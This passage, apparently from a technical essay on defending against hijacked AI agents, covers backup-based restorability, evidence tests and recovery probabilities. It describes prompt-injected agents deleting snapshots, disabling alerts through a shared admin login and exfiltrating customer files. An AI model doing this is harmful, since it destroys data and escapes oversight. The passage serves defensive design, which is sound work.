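Waghmare and Sufi require similar detail before an operator can rate a tool as restorable because of a backup. The operator must declare what the software will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, or the tool returns to its higher class. A saved copy of a private file can't justify a lower class for a payment, a change of access rights, a disclosure or an automatic process triggered by an edit to the file. Their classifier checks these declarations, but whoever deploys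 the agent must ensure they are true.

Their scheme needs one change if the agent may be hijacked. Their rule that whoever acts must also be able to reverse the action makes sense for an honest agent that notices its own mistake. But a hijacked agent has no reason to run the undo, and its write access to the backups becomes a danger. In the shop's claim, a manager therefore runs the restore.

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs also shows that a company loses a safeguard when it stops asking for approval of restorable actions. Of the 15 file additions that met their conditions for restoration, 14 came from runs in which the test included an injected instruction. A simulated backup restored all 15 files exactly, but without the approval request, the company would have depended entirely on the restore in those 14 cases.

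### Evidence for each premise

Each premise needs its own evidence, and a test that is good enough for accidents may be too easy for an attack.

| Premise | Evidence | What to add for a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | An inventory of everything the agent can write to, matched against the backups | Everything it could write to with any credential it can read |
| Survival | Separate credentials for backups, and a failed attempt to delete a test backup with the agent's login | The same attempt through every route the provider offers, not only its dashboard |
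| Notice | Planted faults, with a record of how many staff found and how quickly | Faults planted by someone who knows which alerts exist |
| Restoration | A timed restore drill on a full-sized copy | A drill in which staff can't use the agent's logs or login |
| Confinement | A list of outward channels, including web requests and shared folders | A block, a list of permitted recipients or an explicit exclusion for every channel |

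Small numbers of tests support only modest claims. If staff plant 20 faults and find 18 of them, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. When all of n independent tests succeed, the lowest success rate still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is:

0.05^(1/n)

Five successful restore drills are therefore consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%. The shop would need 59 successes in a row to support a rate of 95% and 299 to support 99%, and few companies will run that many drills.

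Separate credentials are more practical evidence because the shop doesn't have to estimate a rate. An employee can test whether the agent's login can delete the backups, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the login's permissions. The test can still miss a stronger credential in a file the agent can read.

Companies also can't take a success rate from published research on agents with persistent memory. None of the 435 works covered in *Always-On Agents* reports how often recovery succeeded after state was corrupted, or what resources it required. Only 27 (about 6%) offer any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

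The survey's researchers say these counts only estimate the field's makeup, and their searches could have missed relevant work. But they searched specifically for rollback and related topics, so rollback might make up an even smaller share of a neutral sample. It appears in under 10% of the works from the most recent years, up from none in 2023.

STRATUS and Cordon measured recovery from failures, but those failures did not target the saved copies. *ACRFence* tested an attack on the restore process, though it measured duplicate payments, not whether lost data was recovered.

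### Multiplying the premises

Suppose the shop nevertheless estimates how likely each premise is to hold when the agent damages stored data. It chooses 0.99 for coverage, 0.95 for survival, 0.90 for notice and 0.95 for restoration. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

The shop would fail to recover fully from about one incident in five, even though none of its estimates is below 90%. Better monitoring would help most, since raising notice to 0.99 would bring the total to 0.88, while perfect coverage would bring it only to 0.81.

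The calculation assumes independence, so staff would still notice the damage 90% of the time after losing the snapshots. That assumption fails if a single credential, such as the administrator's login at the hosting company, controls both the snapshots and the alerts. An attacker who uses it to delete the snapshots can also turn off the alerts. If the attacker does both, the chance of recovery is close to zero, not 0.80.

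The shop may not know whether the agent can reach such a login. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it can, and assumes that an attacker would then always prevent recovery, the overall chance becomes:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.72

The shared login does more harm by making the estimates wrong than by linking the premises' failures. If 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 were all still correct, the chance that all four premises hold would be between 0.79 and 0.90, however closely their failures were connected. But the shop may have based its 0.95 estimate for snapshot survival on disk failures and accidental deletions, and an attacker with the administrator's login can delete the snapshots at any time.

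Extra backups can give false confidence when one login can delete them all. If two backups each have an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if an attacker has a login that can delete both, the second copy adds almost no protection against that attacker. A single copy under a login the agent can't reach would be safer against a hijacked agent than three copies under a login it can reach.

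The total of 0.80 also leaves out confinement. If a hijacked agent can read the customer file and contact any address, an attacker can almost certainly break confinement by having the agent send the file out, and better backups would not prevent this. Before any attack, the shop has to restrict what the agent can read or where it can send data.
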